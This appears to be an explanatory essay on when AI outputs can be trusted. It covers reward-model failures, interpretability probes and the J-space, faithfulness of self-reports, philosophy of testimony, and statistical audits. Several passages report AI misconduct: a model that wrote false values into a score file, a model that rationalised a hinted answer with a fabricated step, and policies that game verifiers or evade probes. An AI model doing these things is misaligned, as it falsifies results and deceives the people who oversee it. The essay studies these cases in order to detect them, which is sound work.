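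By the end of November, the committee had vouched for the Lean proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, Woit had disputed that this solves half of the prize problem, and nobody had claimed to have proved the mass gap. The announcement's larger claims had less support. OpenAI had said that one of its theories was a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit replies that this theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. He also describes the committee's assessments of the theories with matter particles as highly incomplete.

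## What can the model's internal workings add?

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can examine the calculation that produces its text and scores. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses as input. Researchers have three main tools for interpreting activations.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum predicts something they already know about a set of examples. A probe fitted to solutions marked right or wrong can flag likely errors in new solutions, but it doesn't show what the errors are or whether the model itself uses the information the probe detects.

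A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's activations using a few "features" out of many thousands. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, so one might be labeled "fractions" and another "blank lines". In a reward model, such features could suggest whether a score reflects the arithmetic or the layout.

An attribution graph traces which features influenced later features and the answer for a single prompt. For the flamingo problem, it could show whether the model reached 24 through the intermediate values 12 and 30 or recalled 24 directly.

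### Why a reward model misjudges reasoning models

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used the first two tools on Qwen's process reward model. Seven language models solved mathematics problems. At each step, the language model wrote five possible continuations and the reward model picked one. This raised the accuracy of standard mathematics models by up to 75% of its original value. It didn't help the three reasoning models, and in the worst case it lowered accuracy by 14%.

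To find out why, the team fitted probes to predict the reward model's score from its activations at each layer. Probes on the early layers explained almost none of the variation in scores for text by the standard models, but for text by the reasoning models they explained over 60% of it from the second layer on. The reward model has done little processing by that layer, so something simple about the text must predict much of the score.

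Dontsov and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders and found 50 features that were much more active on reasoning models' text. Forty responded to formatting, such as whitespace, punctuation and special characters, and ten to mathematical content. The team concludes that the reward model has mainly learned to detect style.

The 80% figure doesn't support that, because the team selected features that distinguish reasoning models' text from other text, and formatting is an obvious difference between the two. A feature that detected arithmetic errors equally well in both would not have been selected. The paper's main analysis doesn't test whether the 40 features affect the score, for example by switching them off and scoring the same steps again. A reward model that responded only to style could hardly have helped the standard models so much. Formatting remains a plausible explanation for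 the failure, but the drop in accuracy is the better reason not to use this reward model on reasoning models.

### Editing what a reward model rewards

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changed the internal workings of reward models and measured the effect. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed, covering 13 types of flaw. For about two-thirds of the pairs, two lawyers wrote or revised questions and sound answers on law and compliance. GPT-5-mini then added one flaw to each answer while keeping its length and structure. On average, the eight reward models tested preferred the sound answer between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some types of flaw were much harder. When the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, one model preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time.

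These reward models calculate a score $r$ by multiplying the final activations $h$ by a list of weights $w$ and adding up the results. The team took pairs in which a model had preferred the flawed answer and averaged the difference in activations between the two answers. This gave one direction for each type of flaw they wanted to correct. They then changed the weights:

$$r = w \cdot h, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

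$P$ picks out the part of $w$ that lies along those directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose flawed answers of one type had scored 0.4 higher on average in the pairs that fooled the model. After the edit, their average advantage is $(1-\alpha) \times 0.4$, which is zero at $\alpha = 1$ and −0.1 at $\alpha = 1.25$. The team chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, so in the edited models these features lower an answer's score instead of having no effect. A sound answer that needs no caveats could therefore score lower because it has none.

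Averaging the published results for the eight models gives these rates of preferring the sound answer:

| Test | Original | Further training on the same kinds of flaw | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of flaw that the edit targets | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other types of flaw | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, a separate benchmark | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

The gain on the targeted flaws is large (21.1 points in the paper's text, about 24 in its table) and appears in all eight models. According to the text, every model also improved on the other types of flaw, but the table shows three getting slightly worse. About half of the total gain on RM-Bench came from one model.

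The edit changed the models' preferences, which is better evidence that the directions affect the score than a list of features would be. The result also suggests that style alone isn't the problem. When the team removed only a direction for long, polished writing, performance on the targeted flaws fell by 0.8 points on average, whereas removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. But the team didn't use the edited models to select answers or train a policy. A policy trained on their scores could learn to exploit flaws that the edit doesn't cover.

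### A calculation that ran backwards

Attribution graphs can show that a justification is false even when it looks like an ordinary calculation. Barez and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in which the prompt posed a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model's written calculation used an intermediate value of 0.8 and ended at 4. The internal analysis showed that the model had worked backward from the suggested 4 to get 0.8. For instance, if the last step were to multiply a cosine by 5, the model could get 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5, whatever the cosine's actual value.

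A behavioural test could have shown that the hint changed the answer. The graph also shows how the hint produced a false step in the working, though only for this one prompt.

### Where self-reports come from

A model's account of itself can be accurate by luck, so researchers also ask whether the account would change if the model's internal state changed. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as genuinely introspective only if it passes this test and the model did not infer its state from text it had already written.

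*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) tests Anthropic's Claude models with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to write that word now or later. The J-space is the part of the activations that a few of these patterns can describe. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations.

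In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model answered "rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. They also split the model's fuller representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part worked 59% of the time, although it accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Swapping the outside part at the same strength worked 5% of the time.

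These reports therefore depend on the model's internal state, but they can still be wrong about what the model is doing. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked which language a passage was in, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Only the report depended on the J-space. Something similar might explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 when it had added 36 and 59 another way, though that is a guess.

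Naming a sport is also easier than explaining a choice. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied models' explanations of answers that a planted sentence had changed. The sentence claimed that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, and it raised the rate at which three small models picked that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations credited the sentence. It might still have influenced how the models produced the explanations that didn't mention it.

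Eftekharizadeh looked for that influence using three standard kinds of internal evidence. Each gave a result that looked positive, but none survived a suitable control in the three main models. In the strongest case, one direction in the activations encoded the expert's option almost perfectly, and changing the activations along it shifted the model's next-word probabilities. But a second direction, fitted in the same way after scrambling the labels for the expert's option, produced 61–76% of the same effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on the option. A fourth model passed one test, but the edits in that comparison differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the influence is "not established", which doesn't rule it out.

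Training can produce accurate self-reports that don't depend on what they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that models trained to report internal signals scored well but failed when researchers changed those signals directly. Including such changes in training improved the reports, especially on unfamiliar data. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that faithful self-reports emerge much later in training than the behaviour they describe, so a model may have learned a preference without yet being able to report it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness) than that of other models.

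### Probes for rationalised answers

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to detect answers that a hint had changed, without relying on what the model wrote about itself. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and left out chains of thought that mentioned the hint. A probe applied before the model had written anything predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model, did after reading the full chain of thought. A probe applied at the end did better than GPT-5 nano.

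The probes may have detected only uncertainty, not a motive, since a model that is unsure of its answer is probably more likely to follow a hint. Finding the hint in the activations also doesn't show that it influenced the answer. In two of the models, probes at the end of the reasoning identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time, and they remained accurate when the model had ignored the hint. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that after the model has written its reasoning, a probe may pick up the reason stated in the text. A match between the probe's result and the stated reason then doesn't show that the model had that reason before writing its reasoning.

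### How much better are probes than confidence?

A probe can help decide which answers to accept without explaining anything, but it has to do better than signals that are easier to obtain. The most obvious of these is the model's own confidence, which is informative even when its explanations aren't. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes current models as combining "calibrated self-evaluation with unfaithful self-explanation."

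Balaji's tests of statistical certificates compared a probe with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it had assigned to its own words. When the target was the model's ordinary error rate, the probe typically let the system accept 1.8 times as many answers as confidence did. At three-quarters of that rate, the ratio was 3.1. But at this stricter target, the system accepted only about 10% of answers on average with the probe and about 4% with confidence, and one of the seven models accounted for more than half of the probe's total. The probe's certificates also failed on new tasks and, for one of two models, under best-of-N selection.

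Balaji also tried a signal based on how the Jacobian lens's output changed during the reasoning. The signal's components are easier to interpret than the probe's, but it was worse than confidence at predicting errors for six of the seven models. A signal that is easier to understand may therefore be less accurate.

Using a probe in training would put it under the same pressure as a reward model. If a developer penalises the policy whenever the probe detects deception, the policy can avoid the penalty by being honest or by changing its activations so that the probe misses the deception. Training that doesn't use the probe can also change what it detects. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when they interrupted it. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space even when it wasn't interrupted, and its behaviour improved. Developers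 should therefore retest a probe after each round of training.

### Raising an alarm or justifying trust

Internal evidence is most useful as a warning, because someone can then investigate by other means. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score. It wrote false values into the score file instead, and the word "manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it did so. The word alone wouldn't prove misconduct, but it would give an auditor reason to check the file.

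The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are improperly influenced, and that a probe detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. About 15% of its alarms are then correct, and an answer without an alarm has only a 0.1% chance of being improperly influenced. But the 90% comes from tests on influences that researchers planted. If the probe detects only 20% of the influences nobody thought to test, the absence of an alarm lowers the risk from 1% to only 0.8%. The Jacobian lens can also miss concepts that take several vocabulary items to express, because it looks for single items.

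There is some reason to trust a model's justification if changing the stated reason inside the model changes its answer as expected. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps changed Sonnet 4.5's answer as expected 70% of the time. If the model had explained its original answer by naming the spider, the swap would be good evidence that "spider" was a real step in its reasoning. The evidence is stronger if a control edit of the same size has little effect.

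Such a test shows that the stated reason mattered, but it doesn't rule out other influences. If a model cites experience when it picks a job applicant, changing its internal representation of experience might well change its choice, even if the applicant's sex also mattered.

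## What entitles anyone to rely on a source they have not checked?

Few users could examine a model's activations, and hardly anyone can check a proof in a field they don't know. Philosophers were writing about relying on sources we can't check long before those sources included AI.

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence, as he does with the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. If a patient has good reasons to believe that a doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, the patient has good reasons to believe the diagnosis, even without understanding the doctor's reasons. Working everything out alone would lead to worse beliefs. The patient can sensibly ask other doctors about the first one, but is then relying on them.

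Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Physicists spent about 50 person-years collecting the data, then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 relevant events. One of them said that many co-authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

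He also claims that the patient's reasons are evidence for the doctor's competence but not for the diagnosis. That seems wrong if evidence is whatever makes a claim more probable. But he is right that the patient's belief adds nothing to the doctor's evidence. If a hundred people believe a result because one expert told them, there is still only one expert's evidence for it.

Hardwig requires every chain of appeals to authority to end with someone who has the evidence. A reward model's score may not meet this requirement, because the annotators who labelled the training data read other solutions, and possibly nobody has read the one being scored. If nobody has, it can be reasonable to rely on the score only because the reward model is reliable.

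### Does trust have to be earned?

Philosophers disagree about whether people may believe a speaker they know nothing about. Simion and Kelp's *How to Be an Anti-Reductionist* defines reductionists as those who think that hearers need independent inductive reasons to trust a speaker. Non-reductionists think that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main objections to two views of when hearers may trust a speaker. Reductionism requires hearers to have independent reasons for trust. If they first had to establish that people in general tell the truth, they would need other people's word to check most of what they had heard, which is circular. Establishing that one speaker is reliable on one subject is easier, but three-year-olds can't do even that, and they still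 seem to learn from their parents. Non-reductionism lets hearers trust a speaker unless they have reason for doubt. This allows for the children's learning but appears to permit gullibility. If aliens dropped a notebook, apparently written in English, which reported that tigers had eaten some of their friends, a reader would have no particular reason to doubt it but would be rash to believe it. Some philosophers therefore combine the two views, so that the hearer needs only modest reasons for trust but the speaker must actually be reliable.

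The case for earned trust is stronger for AI systems than for people. One argument for default trust, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, is that people naturally tend to tell the truth and have some sense of when a speaker shouldn't be trusted. We can't assume that a policy trained for high scores tends to tell the truth, and readers in the experiments on persuasive explanations had little sense of when its arguments were wrong. The objection about children also loses its force, because it is reasonable to ask for a track record when a developer can test a reward model on thousands of solutions with known errors.

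### A proof that nobody can survey

The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ in colour. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976 and acknowledged that nobody could check the proof without a computer. The proof has more than a thousand subcases, according to *Proofs Versus Experiments*, and some mathematicians complained that it lacked structure and elegance.

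In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changes what "proof" means. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read through it and see that it works. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martians with a brilliant mathematician called Simon, who at first gives ordinary proofs but later reports only that he has verified a result and that the proof is too long to present. His colleagues trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer is similar. We have better evidence that the computer is reliable than the Martians have about Simon, but because that evidence is about a machine, the theorem rests partly on experiment.

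Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that, by this reasoning, typical mathematical proofs would be empirical too. Anyone who works through a long proof on paper relies on memory, eyesight and ink. Wong objects to an assumption he finds in both arguments. Drawing on the philosopher Tyler Burge, he distinguishes experience that justifies a belief from experience that merely enables someone to have it. A mathematician needs eyesight to read a proof, but the reasoning justifies the theorem.

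Burge uses the term "entitlement" for a right to believe something without being able to defend it. *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* describes an entitled person as someone who follows the norms of reason but may be unable to state them. Burge thinks people are entitled to accept a claim that they understand and that others present as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He extends this to computer results.

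Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with him about the four-colour theorem, because Appel and Haken's program simply automated human forms of reasoning. They don't think the argument covers large language models, whose workings are too opaque for anyone to recognise as automated human reasoning. Attaching a proof checker that automates human checking removes this obstacle, but by the same argument a reward model doesn't, because it is opaque too.

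The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a similar remedy in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986). He wanted to make the four-colour proof more convincing by using the computer more, with a program that people had proved could output "yes" only if the theorem was true. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the theorem that a proof assistant checked in full. People can survey the checker even though they still can't survey all the cases. The same is true of OpenAI's Lean proof about Yang–Mills theory.

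### Reliable at what?

Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, similarly says that an AI system can yield justified outputs without understanding the truth, provided that it reliably tracks the truth.

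The main rival to reliabilism is evidentialism. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, argue that justification depends on the quality of the believer's evidence. If a user trusts an untested reward model that happens to be excellent, simple reliabilism counts the user's belief as justified, while evidentialism doesn't. In practice, anyone deciding whether to use a reward model needs the evidence that evidentialism requires, because they can't base the decision on an error rate they don't know.

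Reliabilism also has to specify which process produced the belief. This is the generality problem. Suppose that a developer has experts check 5,000 answers that a reward model endorsed:

| Description of the process | Answers checked | Wrong | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| This reward model | 5,000 | 400 | 8% |
| This reward model on algebra | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| This reward model on algebra answers selected for their high scores | 100 | 20 | 20% |

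The 5,000 answers include the 1,000, which include the 100 selected answers. A new algebra answer that the system picked from many candidates for its high score fits all three descriptions. Is the chance that it is wrong 8%, 4% or 20%?

Choosing the narrowest description doesn't solve the problem. "This reward model on exactly this answer" is either always right or always wrong, and nobody knows which. Narrow categories also contain little data. If ten endorsed answers of a rare kind all turn out to be right, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

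A workable rule is to describe an answer using every feature known to change the error rate and no others. The description should therefore include selection, which raised the error among accepted answers in some of Balaji's tests, but not the day of the week. The rule gives 20% for the new answer, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. The rule is incomplete because an untested feature may matter just as much.

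Computational reliabilism applies this approach to computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which describes four sources of evidence for reliability: tests of whether the program is correct and fits reality, checks that its results hold under small changes, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. A reward model can have all four kinds of evidence, such as benchmark results, stable scores when someone rewords a solution, a history of use, and labels written by mathematicians.

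The generality problem applies here too, because each kind of evidence covers only the uses it came from. In Tiwari and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen's reward model withstood optimised strings but failed when used in training. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argued in 2019 against trusting simulations by default. They want trust to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. This standard is hard for a reward model to meet, since no theory predicts its error rate on a new kind of proof.

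### Is a score testimony or an instrument reading?

A reward model's score of 0.93 looks more like a thermometer reading than testimony. A person who testifies means to tell the hearer something and can be blamed for lying. Neither is true of a thermometer, which people trust because someone has compared it with a known standard. An AI judge's written verdict looks more like testimony because it is in ordinary language. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) calls such outputs "testimony-like" without assuming that AI systems have beliefs or intentions.

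Whether a judge's verdict counts as testimony or as an instrument reading matters mainly to someone who thinks that testimony deserves default trust. This person may accept testimony without testing it until a reason for doubt turns up, but a reading has to be tested first. A reductionist would require evidence of reliability in either case.

Scores and written verdicts from AI are better treated as instrument readings than as testimony. Adding a fluent paragraph to a score doesn't make the score more accurate, so it still needs just as much testing. Users will still rely partly on testimony, but from people. A user who reads that a reward model has a 5% false-acceptance rate is relying on whoever measured it, and those people can explain their methods and answer for mistakes.

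Calibrating a reward model once is not enough, because a policy trained on its scores changes to produce higher ones. A thermometer doesn't have this problem, since the weather doesn't change in response to its readings.

### Two ways to lose a justification

New information can defeat trust in a source, whether that trust was earned or given by default. Philosophers call such information a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the source's claim is false. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the source is unreliable in this case, which leaves open whether the claim is true.

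Suppose that a reward model endorses a proof that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every natural number $n$. The formula does give primes for every $n$ from 0 to 39, but for $n = 40$ it gives

$$40^2 + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41^2.$$

This rebuts the claim, however good the reward model is. Now suppose the proof is about a different statement, and a user learns that the reward model endorses every proof written in that notation. This undercuts the endorsement. If the endorsement had raised the user's confidence in the statement from 70% to 90%, the user should go back to 70% rather than conclude that the statement is false.

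A reason to doubt a source (a defeater) can itself turn out to be wrong or out of date. A supposed counterexample may contain an arithmetic error, or the report about the notation may concern an older version of the reward model.

Hardwig thinks that laypeople can rarely assess objections to an expert's argument, but he allows them to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or under pressure from colleagues. These are undercutting defeaters, often the only kind a non-specialist can find. A user who can't follow a proof can still ask whether the reward model chose it from a thousand candidates. Some non-reductionists rightly hold that hearers must stay alert to defeaters, since hearers who don't look for them will rarely find any.

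### Proposals from 2026

According to Karnatak and colleagues, justified reliance on a system requires three things besides accuracy. The system must communicate its limits, and users must be able to inspect and contest its outputs. The system must also treat users as people with knowledge of their own and not marginalise their experience. The framework states these principles but doesn't offer a way to measure them.

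The condition about inspection conflicts with Hardwig's argument. A patient can be right to accept a diagnosis even if they cannot inspect or contest the reasons for it. Requiring every user to inspect the output would rule out much reasonable reliance on experts. The condition is more plausible if it requires only that someone competent and independent can do so.

Marchal and colleagues require competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour, such as honesty about uncertainty, of AI systems. Falsifiability is the most useful of these here. It requires a system to provide an audit trail for its conclusions and state the conditions under which they would no longer hold, which would give users specific reasons for doubt to look for. But a model can write an audit trail that doesn't reflect how it reached its conclusion, and the paper acknowledges that current chains of thought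 have this problem.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, offer something that a user can run. Their "reliance certificate" is for choices between two options when nobody can look up the right answer. It tests how far the question can change before the model changes its preference. Suppose that a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students:

| What changes | Example | Result if the preference changes here |
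|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same question ten more times | No Warrant |
| Only the wording | The options in reverse order, or "Which is worse?" | No Warrant |
| The case becomes narrower | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| The case becomes broader or shifts | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that passes all these tests gets Strong Warrant. The user can also use the categories to decide what to find out next. If a recommendation gets Conditional Warrant, for example, the user should ask what kind of student the computer is for.

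Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 everyday and professional questions. GPT-5.6 Sol got Strong Warrant on 36 and No Warrant on 25, while a small Llama model got No Warrant on 81. These ratings often differed from the model's stated confidence. Two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether an artist should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, but their preference changed when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

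The certificate can overstate how widely a recommendation holds, because each of the last two stages uses only eight variations. If a model would change its preference in 10% of reasonable narrower cases, eight variations would have a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) of missing them all.

### Does a stable preference tend to be right?

Vardi and Sedoc compared their certificate with agreement among about 20 people per question. Stronger warrant went with more agreement for all seven models, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.59, though the result was not significant for the small Llama model. They don't claim that the certificate measures truth, and agreement isn't the same as truth either. For example, people split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy.

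A second test comes closer to measuring accuracy. The researchers had experts write or review 40 other questions and their expected categories. For 30 of these, the experts also named the better option. Every model recommendation on those 30 that was rated above No Warrant matched the experts' choice. That is encouraging, but measuring how much stability adds would require knowing how often the unstable recommendations matched too. A capable model might agree with experts on nearly all such questions, whether or not its recommendations were stable.

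Stability is evidence of truth only if right answers are more likely to be stable than wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are right, and let $s_R$ and $s_W$ be the shares of its right and wrong answers that are stable. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{stable}) = \frac{s_R\,p}{s_R\,p + s_W\,(1-p)}.$$

Suppose that 60% of the answers are right and 80% of the right answers are stable. If the wrong answers are mostly guesses and only 40% of them are stable, a stable answer has a 75% chance of being right and an unstable one has a 33% chance. If the wrong answers come from a fixed misconception and 80% of them are stable too, a stable answer has a 60% chance of being right, the same as an unstable one.

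Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything. For example, a model might always prefer the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. Given a laptop and a tablet, it would recommend the laptop to engineers and schoolchildren alike, however often anyone asked and in whatever order the options appeared. Asked which was worse, it would pick the tablet. It would pass every test, although its preferences have nothing to do with computers.

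Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that if anyone could have predicted with certainty that twenty experts would agree, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one of their opinions. The same goes for twenty answers from one model that nearly always repeats itself and, to a lesser degree, for judges whose errors are correlated. Repeating a question can reveal that a model is guessing, but detecting a fixed bias requires varying whatever the bias responds to, such as the names on job applications.

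## When should trust be withdrawn?

Suppose a developer tests a reward model carefully in February and then accepts answers that score above 0.9 without reading them. In March, the developer trains the policy further. Nobody has found an error, but the policy may no longer write the kind of answers tested in February. The developer should stop accepting unread answers until it has retested the reward model. It also has to withdraw trust if an audit starts finding wrong answers, even when nothing has changed.

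### Changes that make old evidence out of date

| What changes | What the developer needs before accepting unread answers again |
|---|---|
| The policy, including further training | Labels on the new policy's answers, and a new threshold |
| The reward model, or an AI judge's prompt | New scores for the old labelled answers, and a new threshold |
| The type of task | Labels on the new task, with strong checks on every answer until then |
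| The selection method, such as choosing from 32 answers instead of one | Labels on answers that went through the same selection |
| The facts or rules that make an answer right | Corrected labels, and a reward model that takes the change into account |

Changing the reward model requires the least rechecking. Experts' verdicts on the old answers still hold, so the new model can score those answers without any new expert work, unless its developers trained it on them. A new type of task requires more rechecking, since Balaji's certified thresholds barely reduced errors on unfamiliar benchmarks.

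A change in the facts is easy to miss because the system itself stays the same. When Arunkumar and colleagues removed one access rule from their verifier, it made the wrong decision on 10.1% of all possible requests. Removing a different rule affected only 2.3%. An audit that used the old rules would have missed these errors. The outdated verifiers still ranked explanations well enough for training, but they would have been unreliable for deciding which requests to allow.

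Choosing from more candidates can also make the chosen answers worse. When Balaji used a probe to choose among Qwen3-4B's answers, accuracy peaked with two candidates and was 3.3 percentage points lower with 32. He makes no firm claim about such differences because the uncertainty is large. Still, a developer should at least run the audit with the number of candidates the system will use.

None of these changes is a reason to discard answers that the system accepted earlier. The February test is still evidence about February's answers.

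### Failures that an audit can find

If the score keeps rising during training while audited accuracy stalls, the developer should stop training on the score and return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) from before the two diverged. The developer should not wait for proof that accuracy has fallen, because a real decline could continue for a long time before anyone could demonstrate it. With 100 audited answers at each of two checkpoints, for example, a drop from 70% to 65% is less than one standard error of the difference.

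A saturated score, where nearly every answer gets full marks, is harmless if nearly every answer is right. Only an audit can show whether they are right. If the audit finds many errors, training needs a stricter verifier, and users need strong checks because a high score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

A developer can detect padding early by counting the features that explanations cite. In the two runs that Arunkumar and colleagues trained against their sufficiency verifier, this count rose above that of every other run within the first third of training. The explanations were not unusually long, so a length check would have missed the padding. By the end, the verifier, which measured only recall, gave padded explanations an average score of 0.974, although their true score was 0.692. The remedy is to halt training and change the reward, for example by penalising unnecessary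 reasons.

Changing the question can also reveal that an explanation is unreliable. Suppose a model cites experience as the reason for its choice of job applicant, but its choice changes when the employer swaps the applicants' names. The employer should then stop treating the model's explanations as evidence of why it made a choice, and test its choices directly. Recalibrating a reward model wouldn't help, and the failure isn't a reason to distrust the model's proofs.

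### A continuing audit

The basis of an audit is a random sample of the answers that the system accepted without a strong check. Reading only the answers that users complain about would miss convincing errors. If a share $e$ of the accepted answers are wrong, the chance that $m$ random ones are all right is about $(1-e)^m$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $e$ gives the 95% upper limit after $m$ readings without an error:

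$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}.$$

If 60 readings turn up no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 4.9%. One error among the 60 raises the limit to 7.7%. Getting it down to 1% takes 299 readings with no errors.

This assumes that the auditors notice every error, which even experts don't. A team can test them by adding answers with known flaws to the sample. If the auditors catch 80% of these and find no errors in 60 ordinary answers, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.9%/0.8, or 6.1%. Natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the true limit could be higher. The auditors shouldn't see the scores, because they might read highly rated answers less carefully.

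One sample for the whole system can also hide a category with many wrong answers. If 90% of accepted answers are about algebra and 10% about geometry, a random sample of 60 will include only about six on geometry. Even if all six are right, up to 39% of the geometry answers could be wrong, so each category that matters needs its own sample.

### An alarm that allows for repeated looks

These limits hold for a single sample of a size fixed in advance. Suppose a team reads 60 answers every week and treats any sample without errors as proof that the error rate is below 5%. If the rate is really 5%, each sample has a 4.6% chance of containing no errors, but the chance of getting at least one such sample in a year is 91%. Likewise, a weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year.

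A sequential test allows the team to look after every reading. Say that an error rate of 2% is acceptable and 10% is not. The team starts with an evidence score $E$ of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.10/0.02, or 5, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. After $n$ readings with $k$ errors,

$$E = 5^k \times 0.918^{\,n-k}.$$

The team raises the alarm when $E$ reaches 20. Suppose the 9th, 17th and 23rd answers are wrong. $E$ is about 2.5 after the first error, 7.0 after the second and 22.8 after the third, so the alarm goes off at reading 23. In general, it goes off if the errors come this quickly:

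| Errors found | Alarm if they occur within |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 readings |
| 3 | 24 readings |
| 4 | 44 readings |
| 5 | 64 readings |

If the true error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918, which is 1. $E$ then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, because if it were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would end up with more than $1 on average. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the audit runs. If the error rate is 10%, the alarm goes off after about 40 readings on average.

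The rule is slow to detect an error rate in between. At 5%, $E$ hardly moves on average, so a team that can't tolerate 5% should replace the 10% with a lower figure. A long good record also delays the alarm. After 100 right answers in a row, $E$ is about 0.0002, and even if every later answer were wrong, the alarm would sound only after eight errors. The team can avoid this by resetting $E$ to 1 every quarter. Sounding the alarm at 80 instead of 20 would then keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole year at or below 4 × 1/80, or 5% as before.

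### Answers accepted before the alarm

An alarm doesn't show when the failure began, so every answer endorsed since the last audit that supported the score is suspect. If the records tie the failure to a later change, such as an update to the policy, only the answers endorsed after that change are suspect. Most of the suspect answers may still be right, because the alarm weakens the reason to trust them without showing that they are wrong.

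The team then has to find out what depends on the suspect answers. A lemma can support many later results, and the sign error in one of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts also affected two related manuscripts. If the team used the accepted answers as training data, later models may have learned the mistakes.

Experts can't reread everything at once, so they should start where an hour of checking prevents the most harm. Here are four invented cases, each with a 10% chance of being wrong:

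| Accepted answer | Cost if wrong | Time to check | Expected hours saved per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing formula in daily use | 100 hours | 1 hour | 10 |
| Lemma that 12 later results use | 400 hours | 8 hours | 5 |
| Long proof that nothing uses yet | 50 hours | 20 hours | 0.25 |
| Practice question for one student | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 0.2 |

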